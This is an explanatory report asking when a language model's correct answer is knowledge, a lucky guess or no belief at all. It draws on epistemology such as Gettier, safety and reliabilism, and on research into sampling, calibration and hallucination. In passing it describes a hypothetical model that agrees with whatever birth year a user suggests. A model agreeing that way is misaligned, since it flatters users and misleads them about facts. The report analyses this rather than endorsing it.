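# When a language model's correct answer is knowledge, a guess or no belief at all

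## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by generating text. Most tests of these models compare the answer with an answer key and mark it right or wrong. In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, most philosophers hold that a person who is right by accident does not know the answer. A model's correct answer could also be accidental, and researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything at all.

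### One answer, four histories

Suppose someone asks a model what year a little-known botanist was born, and the model correctly answers "1931". At least four different things could have produced that answer. All four cases are hypothetical, and they recur throughout the rest of the report.

- Case A: the model gives 1931 in 19 of 20 repeats and under every rewording of the question, because reliable texts in its training data gave that year.
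- Case B: the model gives 1931 once in 20 repeats. The other 19 answers scatter over a dozen years, and the person asking happened to see the correct one.
- Case C: the model answers yes to "Was she born in 1931?" and, in a fresh conversation, also answers yes to "Was she born in 1934?".
- Case D: the model gives 1931 in 19 of 20 repeats, as in case A, but only because its training data included a false article about another woman of the same name. The article's year was wrong for the namesake and happens to be right for the botanist.

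*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example similar to case B. The model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. If his birthday had been 15 June, the second answer would have been correct, but the model would have produced it in the same way.

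### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever its predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a second stage, post-training, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Anything the model retains about the botanist's birth year is stored in the weights, usually with no record of which text it came from.

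When a question arrives, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This step is sampling. The chosen token joins the text, and the computation runs again for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product:

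p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model writes the year as "19" followed by "31", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, then "1931" has a probability of 0.45.

The temperature setting controls how much the sampling varies. The software divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. Suppose three years have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the model in case B would return one year almost every time and look like the model in case A. The twenty repeats in the four cases assume a temperature well above zero.

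A model's wording can vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. The post attributes this kind of variation mainly to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. All 1,000 texts gave Feynman's birth date as 11 May 1918. They first differed just after the date, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Counting distinct texts would therefore make the model look unsure of the birth date, even though it gave the same one every time.

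Many current models also generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model computes each later token from text that includes those steps, so an early error can carry through to the final answer. Developers also connect models to tools such as web search. If a model looks up the botanist, the document it finds becomes part of its input, and its answer may then depend little on its training.

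### Why a token's probability is not yet a credence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) give several arguments against reading the 0.45 above as the model's credence that the botanist was born in 1931.

One reason is that a proposition has many wordings. "1931", "in 1931" and "She was born in 1931" split the probability of a single claim. A researcher can group such phrasings and add up their probabilities, but it is unclear which group "probably 1931" belongs in. Another is that training text reflects what people bother to write. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and language models have shown a bias towards describing bananas as green.

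The most basic reason a model's output probabilities can differ from its credences is that its answers may serve to be correct rather than to report confidence. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that gets credit only for correct predictions does best by outputting "heads" every time. The probability of that token should therefore approach 1, even though the right credence in heads is still 0.6. Wagner and Abend give a similar example about birth dates. When asked when a man named Mark Bils was born, one model might reply "March 22, 1958" and another might give the same date but add that it is not sure. If the goal is accuracy, both should give the best available date every time, however confident they are.

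This matters for cases A and D. Giving the same answer nineteen times out of twenty does not show that a model has a credence of 0.95 in it, because after post-training, a model with weak evidence for 1931 and even weaker evidence for every other year could answer the same way. But the argument describes an ideal predictor, and actual models may not be ideal. The scattered answers in case B are still a reason to doubt that the model has settled on a year.

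Wagner and Abend's alternative is to ask the model to state a probability. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) likewise distinguishes this stated probability from the probabilities of the next token and of a whole phrase. A stated probability is also just an output, and its quality varies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred an underlying belief for each test case from a large number of a model's responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary, and the inferred belief itself was less coherently related to the models' behavior.

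Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. About 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 0.7 confidence are right. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so it cannot show that any particular correct answer was more than luck.

### Three senses of "unsupported"

Researchers call an answer unsupported for three different reasons, and an answer can be unsupported in one sense while having excellent support in another.

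In the narrowest sense, nothing in the prompt or tool results supports the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) measured this by giving two models reference material that covered only parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a claim that went beyond the material on 71% of the parts the material left out (140 of 196), and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90% (161 of 178). Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut the rates to 0% and 6%. The high rates therefore reflect what the models do without guidance on how to use a document. Some of the added claims may also have been true and well supported by the models' training.

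An answer can also lack a reliable basis in training. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern lets a model work one out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker test. It counts a statement as hallucinated when the statement is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and it exempts anything that some part of the training data supports. Case D passes this test because an article did contain the year, but the answer still lacks a reliable basis, because the article was false and about someone other than the botanist.

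In the third sense, an answer may follow a chain of reasoning that does not establish it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct final answers, depending on the model. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports something similar in compiler optimisation, the tuning of how software translates a program into machine code. Models often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong explanation of why. Flawed steps show that the stated reasoning does not support the answer, but something else might, such as a well-learned fact that the model would have output anyway.

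The prompt and the training data can also differ in whether they support a given reply. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, a model replies "Paris". The reply is true and supported by training, but not by the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) accordingly tests the sources separately. In its December 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on factual questions without tools, 73.2% with a search tool and 62.1% on staying within a supplied document. Calling the answer in case A simply "unsupported" would mislead, because training gives it a good basis even though the prompt contains no evidence about the botanist and the model states no reasoning.

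### Knowledge, lucky true belief, guess and non-belief

In this report, a belief is a stable attitude of taking something to be true, which shows across different wordings, related questions and choices. A single output is weak evidence of a belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete a paraphrase with "Hamburg".

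Knowledge is, at a minimum, a true belief whose truth is not an accident. A lucky true belief is one that is true by accident, given how it was formed. One way to define "not an accident" is a condition philosophers call safety, which a belief meets if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Case D fails this condition because the model would have output 1928 just as steadily if the article had printed 1928. Case A meets it, provided that the reliable texts could not easily have been wrong.

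A guess is an answer given without settled belief that it is right. It can be random or informed, and a lucky guess is one that turns out to be correct. Someone who calls heads before a coin toss need not believe that the coin will land heads. On most accounts, the model in case B can answer 1931 in much the same way, without believing it.

Non-belief is the absence of a belief on a question. It is local if it is confined to one question, as seems to happen in case C, where the model assents to two incompatible years and so seems to have no view on which is right. Non-belief is general if the system has no beliefs at all. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or intentions, but still judges their outputs by whether the system has grounds for them. For example, "Your package arrives Tuesday" is unjustified when the system has no tracking data. On this view, the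 model has no belief in cases A and D either, although its answer has better grounds in case A than in case D.

Several terms are easily confused with non-belief. Suspension of judgement is a settled attitude of leaving a question open. A historian who has compared conflicting parish records and declines to pick a year has this attitude, whereas someone who has never heard of the botanist has no attitude to the question at all. Abstention is the behaviour of declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and a model can be trained to do it whatever its internal state. Commitment is the responsibility for a claim's truth that a speaker takes on by asserting it, with or without believing it. A press officer reading out a prepared statement takes on some of this responsibility. Researchers who want evidence from inside the model often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read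 some property from the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

Accuracy cannot sort answers into these categories, because a grader with the answer key would mark "1931" correct in all four cases. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) measured the gap between correct and supported answers in a small experiment with the model Qwen3-32B. Each task showed a table of five candidates with one decisive entry missing. The instructions stated that a missing entry meant "unknown", and the model could have looked it up with one tool call. In 21 of 64 tasks, the model named a candidate without sufficient evidence. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong, depending on a value the model had never seen. Overall, 54 of the 64 answers (84%) were correct, but only 43 (67%) were supported. The tasks are artificial, so the rate is weak evidence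 about ordinary use, but the experimenter controls exactly what evidence the model has, which is not true of questions about birth years.

In the botanist example, repeating the question reveals case B, and asking about a rival year reveals case C. Neither test separates case D from case A, because the model may answer every repeat, rewording and follow-up the same way in both. Those two cases differ in where the year came from, and finding that out requires tracing the answer back to the training data or controlling what that data contained.

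## Philosophical arguments about when a true answer is knowledge

Cases A and D raise an old problem in epistemology, which is how two believers can hold the same true belief equally firmly when only one of them seems to know it. Most philosophers respond that knowledge requires something besides true belief, but they disagree about whether this condition should concern the believer's reasons, the believer's connection to the facts or the process that produced the belief. Cases B and C are not knowledge on any of the main theories. Case D is knowledge on some of them but not others, and on some even case A is not knowledge. The theories apply only to beliefs, so they apply to cases A and D only if a model with such a stable answer believes it.

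### Justified true belief and Gettier's counterexamples

According to the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains that the belief must be outright belief, which is more than being fairly confident. Cases B and C fail the belief condition because the model has not settled on a year in either case.

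In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who deduces a proposition from a justified belief is also justified in believing that proposition.

In Gettier's first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because it is true because of coins he has never counted. In the second example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random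 and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so this conclusion is also true without being knowledge.

A language model could end up in Smith's position through a faulty tool. Suppose a model looks up the temperature in Oslo using a weather service that is normally reliable. The service stopped updating 24 hours ago, when it showed 14°C, and the temperature now happens to be 14°C. If the model believes the reading, its belief is well supported but true only by coincidence.

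A Gettier case requires a justified belief that is true by accident, so people are usually mistaken when they call any correct chatbot answer a Gettier case on the grounds that the chatbot was right without knowing. Smith has excellent evidence, and so does the model that consulted the weather service. In cases B and C the model has no settled belief, and in case A its belief is not true by accident.

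Whether the remaining case, D, is a Gettier case depends on what justification requires. If a believer must be able to cite good reasons, the model probably has no justification, so its answer is a lucky true belief but not a Gettier case. If a belief only has to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as recalling what texts report about a named person, the model's belief is justified and case D is a Gettier case. *The Polite Liar* denies that models have beliefs, which would mean that no chatbot answer is a Gettier case.

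### Sensitivity and safety

Many philosophers reacted to Gettier by looking for a condition that excludes accidental truth directly. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a person who knows something tracks whether it is true. He replaced justification with two conditionals about what the person would have believed in other circumstances:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe p.
- Adherence: if p were true, S would believe p.

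Nozick required S to use the same method in the imagined circumstances. Philosophers evaluate such a conditional by considering the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and everything else is as close as possible to the actual situation.

Sensitivity separates case A from case D. If the botanist had been born in 1930, the reliable texts would presumably have given 1930, and the model in case A would have learned that year instead. The model in case D would still have answered 1931, because its year came from an article about someone else.

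If knowledge requires sensitivity, a believer could know one thing, correctly deduce another from it, and still not know the second. If the botanist was born in 1931, it follows that the reference works do not all wrongly give 1931 as her birth year. The model's belief that she was born in 1931 is sensitive in case A, but a belief that the reference works are not all wrong in this way would not be. If they were, the model would have no sign of it and would still believe they were not. Nozick accepted this result, but many philosophers treat it as a reason to reject his condition.

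Safety turns the conditional around:

- Safety: if S were to believe p, p would be true.

Ernest Sosa defended this condition in 1999, and Timothy Williamson (2000) and Duncan Pritchard (2005) developed versions of it. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, groups all three with Nozick under "anti-luck" reliabilism. Safety is not equivalent to sensitivity, because reversing a conditional about what would have happened can change whether it is true. The model's belief in q is safe as long as the reference works could not easily all have been wrong, because q is then true in every situation close to the actual one. The belief is still insensitive, because the model would go on accepting q in the remote situation where q is false.

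Safety also comes in a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version applies only to the belief in p. Suppose someone picks a number at random and comes to believe that 17 × 23 = 391. The equation could not have been false, so the belief counts as safe however the person formed it. To avoid this result, many defenders of safety use the broad version, which also covers other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced, such as the belief that 17 × 23 = 381.

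The narrow version does not exclude case D. The botanist could hardly have been born in a different year, so the model is right in every nearby situation where it believes "1931". The broad version does exclude the case, because it also counts the false answer the model would have believed if the article had printed a different year.

Even that verdict depends on where the article got its year. Suppose the writer had confused the two women and copied the botanist's birth year from a good source. The article would still be wrong about the namesake, but the model's answer would trace back to the botanist's actual birth and be much harder to call an accident.

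### Whether repeated questions sample the nearby cases

The share of correct answers when a model is asked the same question many times is an inadequate measure of safety, because each repeat only draws again from the same probabilities. The weights, the training data and the facts about the botanist all stay fixed. They also stay fixed when the question is reworded, which changes only the input.

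These variations do capture how case B could easily have gone wrong, since another draw would probably have given a false year. If most repeats are wrong, that is good evidence that a correct answer was not safe.

A high share of correct repeats is much weaker evidence that an answer is safe. In case D, the accident happened before training, when someone printed the article. A researcher could vary that only by changing the article and retraining the model, or by comparing models trained on different texts.

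Resampling can also make a model's answer look less secure than it is. A high temperature produces answers that the model would almost never give in normal use, and a misleading rewording might confuse even a person who knows the answer. The definition of safety doesn't settle whether the temperature is part of the method that must stay the same, or which rewordings count as nearby.

A belief can also be very likely to be true without being safe. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argues that the owner of a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose, however many tickets there are. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out this argument and BonJour's wider case against theories like Nozick's. A defender of safety can explain the lottery verdict by pointing out that the ticket would win if just a few balls fell differently, which is a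 very small change. By the same reasoning, a model that gives the correct year with probability 0.999 might still lack a safe belief, because a different random draw could have produced the wrong year. Some versions of safety allow a few nearby errors and would count this model's belief as safe.

### Reliable processes and the generality problem

In Alvin Goldman's original reliabilist theory of 1976, as Nagel (2012) summarises it in *Knowledge and Reliability*, a true belief is knowledge when a reliable cognitive mechanism produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman extended the idea to justification in 1979, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification. Reliabilism suits language models better than the traditional analysis because it does not require a believer to have reasons in mind.

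The difficulty is that the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the classic statement of this generality problem in 1998. Suppose a model answers 90% of general-knowledge questions correctly, 70% of questions about birth years, and 20% of questions about the birth years of people who appear in only one training document. The process behind the answer in case D could belong to all three types. It also belongs to the type "repeating the year in this particular article", which gives the right year for the botanist and the wrong one for the woman the article is about. We can't apply the theory until someone specifies which type matters.

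Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, proposes to identify the type of process that produced a belief by specifying the believer's task and the strategy used for it. In Wallis's example, a city dweller is bad at telling barns from other farm buildings but very good at recognising red barns. If the task is to judge buildings one at a time, recognising red barns is a separate process, and it yields knowledge that a particular building is a barn. If the task is to count every barn in the area, the person must also use the weak strategy for the other buildings, so the total is not knowledge.

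The distinction also applies to models. If a model recalls well-documented birth years and improvises the rest, it could know when Darwin was born without knowing the average birth year of a hundred obscure botanists. But someone would first have to show that the model uses two different strategies. Wallis concedes that even well-informed people may disagree about how to specify a task.

Case D shows why a generally reliable process is not enough for knowledge. Recalling what texts report about a named person may produce correct answers most of the time, but the answer in case D may still be correct by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers situations linked to the particular case. Goldman's 1986 theory of knowledge required both. The model's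 process in case D could be globally reliable, but it is not locally reliable if the article could easily have given a different year.

### Being right because of an ability

Sosa later proposed an account that handles cases like D without considering nearby situations. He compared a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back into the target. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true and adroit if it shows the believer's ability to find the truth. On Sosa's account, knowledge is apt belief, which is belief that is true because of that ability.

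In case D the model's ability to absorb and recall what it reads may have worked perfectly. The answer is true because the article's mistake happened to match the botanist, so it is accurate and arguably adroit, but not apt. The answer in case B is accurate but not adroit. Linda Zagzebski, whose theory also explains knowledge through intellectual virtues, describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because someone fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the convicted man for the real killer, so the right person goes to prison. Fierro and colleagues retell this case to explain why she does not count accidental success as an act of virtue.

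A belief can be apt without being safe. In an example of Goldman's, a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of barn façades and believes that it is a barn. The belief is unsafe, because the driver could easily have been looking at a façade. Sosa allows that an apt belief need not be safe, so he can count this one as a basic kind of knowledge. A model would be in an equivalent position if the web had one correct page about the botanist and ten wrong ones, and a random filter kept only the correct page for training.

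The luck would have been harmless if the correct page had been the only one. The philosopher Colin Cheyne gives the example of someone who looks out of a window once all morning, just as an acquaintance walks past, and so comes to believe that the acquaintance is in town. The person was lucky to form the belief, but its truth was not a matter of luck. Much of what a model learns depends on this kind of luck in forming beliefs, because developers collect and filter its training text with little regard to any particular botanist.

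### Reliability without a grasp of one's reasons

Reliabilism, sensitivity, safety and aptness are all externalist accounts, which means a person can meet their conditions without having any idea that they do. BonJour objected to such accounts in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) with a series of cases about clairvoyants. In the last case, Norman's clairvoyance never errs, but he has no reason to think that he has such a gift or that he lacks it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and he has no other information about where the President is. The belief is true and reliably produced.

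BonJour holds that Norman is still irrational to believe this, because nothing supports it from his own point of view. Hauptli also reports a supporting argument about betting. Norman believes on ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If he had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be more rational to bet on the one about the Attorney General, even though the clairvoyant belief is just as reliable. Someone who knew about Norman's record could use him like a thermometer, but then the observer, rather than Norman, would know where the President was.

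Case A resembles Norman's because the model usually has no record of its sources. If BonJour is right, the model's answer may not be knowledge even though it came from reliable sources. A user with good evidence that the model is accurate on such questions could still come to know the year from its answer, even if the model doesn't know it.

Goldman agreed that cases like this do not look like knowledge, but attributed that impression to how people judge. On his view, people compare a way of forming beliefs with familiar examples, and clairvoyance matches none of the good ones, such as sight and memory. Nagel replies that this would explain why people have no clear reaction to the case, but not why they have a negative one.

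Nagel's own defence of reliabilism starts from a later version of the case and from Keith Lehrer's character Mr Truetemp. A device in Truetemp's head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without knowing where they come from. Nagel points out that Truetemp has the thoughts first and accepts them afterwards. Accepting puzzling thoughts without question is an unreliable way to form beliefs, even if all of these thoughts happen to be true, because reliability depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. On this reading, Truetemp does not form his beliefs reliably, so he is not a counterexample to reliabilism.

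Wallis objects more simply that readers already distrust clairvoyance. He doubts that people would have a strong intuition either way if Norman used an unnamed but perfectly reliable process. Another reply, which Hauptli takes from Robert Fogelin, is that people usually know how their limbs are positioned without looking, though most have never heard of the sense they are using. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016), though sympathetic to reliabilism, judges several existing replies unsuccessful and appeals to higher-order defeat, roughly the idea that a person can have reason to distrust the source of a belief.

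Fogelin's reply seems to me the strongest of these for case A.

People seldom remember where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but few philosophers would deny that they know it. A rule that excluded case A for lack of a remembered source would also exclude much of human memory. Nagel's point about acceptance applies to a different kind of model, one that has absorbed the correct year but also agrees with whatever year a user suggests. Its habit of agreeing is unreliable even if what it absorbed is reliable.

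### Knowledge as true belief, and knowledge without a definition

Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is true belief, with no further condition. A lucky guess is still not knowledge on his view, because he denies that a guess is a belief. Aikin (2010), in *'Knowledge is True Belief' Rebutted*, sets out the two main arguments for the view.

One argument uses the examples of a mathematician who sees the solution to a problem in a flash, before finding any proof, and a parent who rightly believes in a son's innocence while the evidence against him piles up. Sartwell thinks that both of them know. Aikin agrees about the mathematician, but argues that the years of training behind the insight may justify the belief. He denies that the parent knows, and compares the parent to a gambler who bets his house on the number three because he loves that number. If three comes up, the casino has no reason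 to dispute the gambler's claim that he knew, but in Aikin's view the claim is still false.

Sartwell's other argument is a dilemma about why justification matters. If people value justification only as a means to true belief, it is a test for knowledge rather than part of what knowledge is. If they value it for its own sake, then knowledge has two goals that can conflict, which Sartwell considers incoherent. Aikin replies that a good sport must both play well and play by the rules, and that the idea of a good sport is still coherent even though those goals can conflict.

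On Sartwell's view, the model in case D knows the year, provided that it has a belief, and so does the model in case A. The view is hard to reconcile with Gettier's examples, because Smith is not guessing. He firmly believes his conclusion, and it fits with everything else he believes. Still, Sartwell's treatment of guessing shows that a lucky guess can fail to be knowledge because it is not a belief, whatever its justification.

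Williamson also gives up on adding conditions to true belief, but for the opposite reason. He treats knowledge as the basic notion and explains belief and justification in terms of it. On this view, knowing entails truth, belief and safety, but no list of such conditions defines it. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, and this gives the view some support. Because the view doesn't define knowledge, it offers no independent checklist for the four cases. Deciding whether an error was close enough to spoil safety may require first judging whether the believer knew.

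### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts into definitions that researchers could apply to a language model M. They write that M believes p when it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also define a stronger notion, belief⁺, which requires that M believes p, believes everything that p entails, and does not believe anything that entails that p is false.

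| Name | M knows p if and only if | Philosopher credited |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | p is true ∧ M believes⁺ p | Sartwell |
| j-knowledge | p is true ∧ M believes p ∧ M, or its inference that p, is partially interpretable | Nozick |
| g-knowledge | M includes p in its knowledge bank | Williamson |
| v-knowledge | p is true ∧ M believes p ∧ M's cause for believing p is motivated only by truthfulness | Zagzebski |
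| p-knowledge | M probably tb-knows p ∧ M probably tb-knows q, for relevant q that M believes if it believes p | J. L. Austin |

Several of these attributions are unreliable. Nozick is known for the tracking conditionals, which he offered to replace justification. According to a footnote in the paper, Gettier challenged Nozick's definition with a story about a dog that looks like a sheep. But Gettier wrote 18 years before Nozick's book, named Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer as his targets, and did not use the sheep example. Austin's essay is better known for comparing "I know" with "I promise" than for a theory of successful prediction.

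Some of the formulas also differ from the views they are meant to capture. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, but the formula for g-knowledge does not mention truth. On the most extreme reading that Fierro and colleagues consider, a model g-knows whatever it outputs. That their survey respondents rejected g-knowledge is therefore little evidence against Williamson. The passage they quote from Sartwell requires a belief to belong to a system of beliefs, which is far weaker than requiring the believer to believe everything it entails. No human meets the stronger requirement, since the axioms of arithmetic entail theorems that nobody has thought of. The formula for v-knowledge requires a good motive for the belief, which Zagzebski's judge had, but omits her requirement that the believer succeed because of that motive.

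Fierro and colleagues showed how the definitions can disagree by testing whether the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct knows that platypuses are mammals (p). The model answered that they are, so it believes p. It also answered that they have fur, as p implies. But it replied that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. These two answers entail that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not believe⁺ p and does not have tb-knowledge of p.

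The researchers then asked for a step-by-step explanation. The model defined mammals, listed the platypus's fur and milk, and described egg-laying as one of its unusual features. Because these steps were correct, the researchers concluded that the model j-knows that platypuses are mammals. They also credited it with p-knowledge because its belief about mammals and eggs is true most of the time. That conclusion depends on reading "probably" loosely, because the formula for p-knowledge refers back to tb-knowledge, and the model had just failed the test for tb-knowledge.

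Whether this is a failure depends on how one reads "mammals do not lay eggs". People say that birds fly while knowing that penguins do not. The two answers contradict the claim about platypuses only if the model meant that no mammal lays eggs. Its step-by-step explanation said that platypuses lay eggs unlike "most other mammals", which suggests that it allowed for exceptions. "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a better test question.

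The j-knowledge test can miss the problem in case D. A researcher may trace the belief to training data that unambiguously states p instead of checking the model's reasoning. A method that matched only names and years would find the article about the namesake and count the answer as justified. For v-knowledge, Fierro and colleagues suggest also checking, for instance with a probe, whether the model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data. This check would catch case D only if something about the article marked it as unreliable, and a misprint in a respectable newspaper might leave no such mark.

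## Philosophical arguments about belief, guessing and commitment

Whether the model in case A knows the botanist's birth year depends partly on whether it believes she was born in 1931. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires, and on some recent accounts a best guess counts as a belief.

### Four accounts of belief

On a representational account, a belief is a stored representation that plays a particular role in the believer's thinking. Jerry Fodor compared it to a sentence in an inner language. On this account, a model's answer is only evidence of what it has stored. In case B, the model may have stored nothing about the year, or it may have stored 1931 in a form that the question rarely retrieves.

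In case C the model may even have stored both years. The philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had beliefs about the street, but they were inconsistent and he relied on different ones on different occasions. A researcher could test for this by asking the model about more years. If it also says yes to 1927 and 1940, it is probably just agreeing with the question.

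On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and react in certain ways. The model in case B has no steady disposition to say 1931. The model in case C is disposed to say yes to 1931, but anyone who believed the year was 1931 would also be disposed to say no to 1934.

Eric Schwitzgebel's version compares a person's dispositions with all those typical of a believer, including dispositions to have feelings such as surprise. When the match is only partial, he argues, the question "Does she believe it?" has no yes-or-no answer. In one of his examples, a person slowly forgets a college acquaintance's surname over the decades, and at some point can no longer produce it but would still pick it out of a list. A model that seldom produces 1931 unprompted but reliably chooses it from four options is in a similar state.

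What people do can also conflict with what they say. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon who sincerely says it will hold her weight, yet trembles and hurries across. If sincere judgement determines what people believe, she believes the bridge is safe. Schwitzgebel would call her another in-between case.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar gap between the pattern in language models' choices and what the models reported about it. They had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and efficacy, and fitted a simple statistical model to the choices. The statistical model predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the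 time.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that what a system believes depends on which beliefs help predict its behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* starts from Goldstein and Lederman's version of this view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In case B, the hypothesis that the model believes "1931" predicts only one answer in twenty. If the dozen other years all lie near 1930, the model may still believe that the botanist was born around then. In case C, the hypothesis that the model agrees with whatever year the user mentions predicts its answers better than any belief about the botanist does.

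The remaining account, often called Lockean, defines belief as credence above some threshold, which most defenders set no lower than 0.5. The model in case B presumably gives 1931 a credence far below that. In case C, the two years exclude each other, so coherent credences in them can't add up to more than 1 and can't both be above 0.5.

### How weak belief might be

All four accounts can treat belief as a fairly strong commitment to a proposition. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that the everyday notion is much weaker, and that a person can believe something on less evidence than they would need to assert it. People often say "I think it'll rain, but I'm not sure", and nobody finds this irrational, but they would need more evidence to simply assert that it will rain.

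Holguín (2022) takes this much further in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*. Suppose Alice holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is reasonable to reply "I think Alice will", although she will probably lose. The same reply is reasonable if Alice holds ten of 1,000 tickets and nobody else holds more than one, even though her chance of winning is then only 1%. The example can be changed to make her chance as small as one likes.

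No confidence threshold, however low, determines whether someone can reasonably think that something will happen, because it also matters how likely they consider the alternatives. For example, one bettor might give horses A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25% of winning a race, while another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. The first can reasonably think that A will win, but the second can't, despite having more confidence in A, because they consider B more likely to win.

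Holguín concludes that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. A guess can combine several answers, but a rational one never leaves out an answer that is at least as likely as one it includes. Suppose horses A, B, C and D have chances of winning of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. A rational guess could be that A will win, that A or B will win, or only that one of the four will win. It could not be that A or C will win, because that leaves out B, which is more likely to win than C.

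A person's best guess depends on the question as well as the evidence. Suppose James Bond is in London with probability 40%, and in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich with probability 20% each. A rational person can answer "London" when asked which city he is in and "Germany" when asked which country. Each answer is the most likely option for its question, although the two look contradictory. A researcher who got both answers from a model might wrongly conclude that it had no view. Rewording a question therefore tests for belief only if the new version has the same possible answers.

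Because several guesses can be rational on the same evidence, two people with identical credences may think different things. Holguín says that each person's choice, often an unconscious one, determines what they think. This makes the weak kind of belief hard to detect, since he allows that the two people would place the same bets and rely on the same premises, and would differ only in what they say they think.

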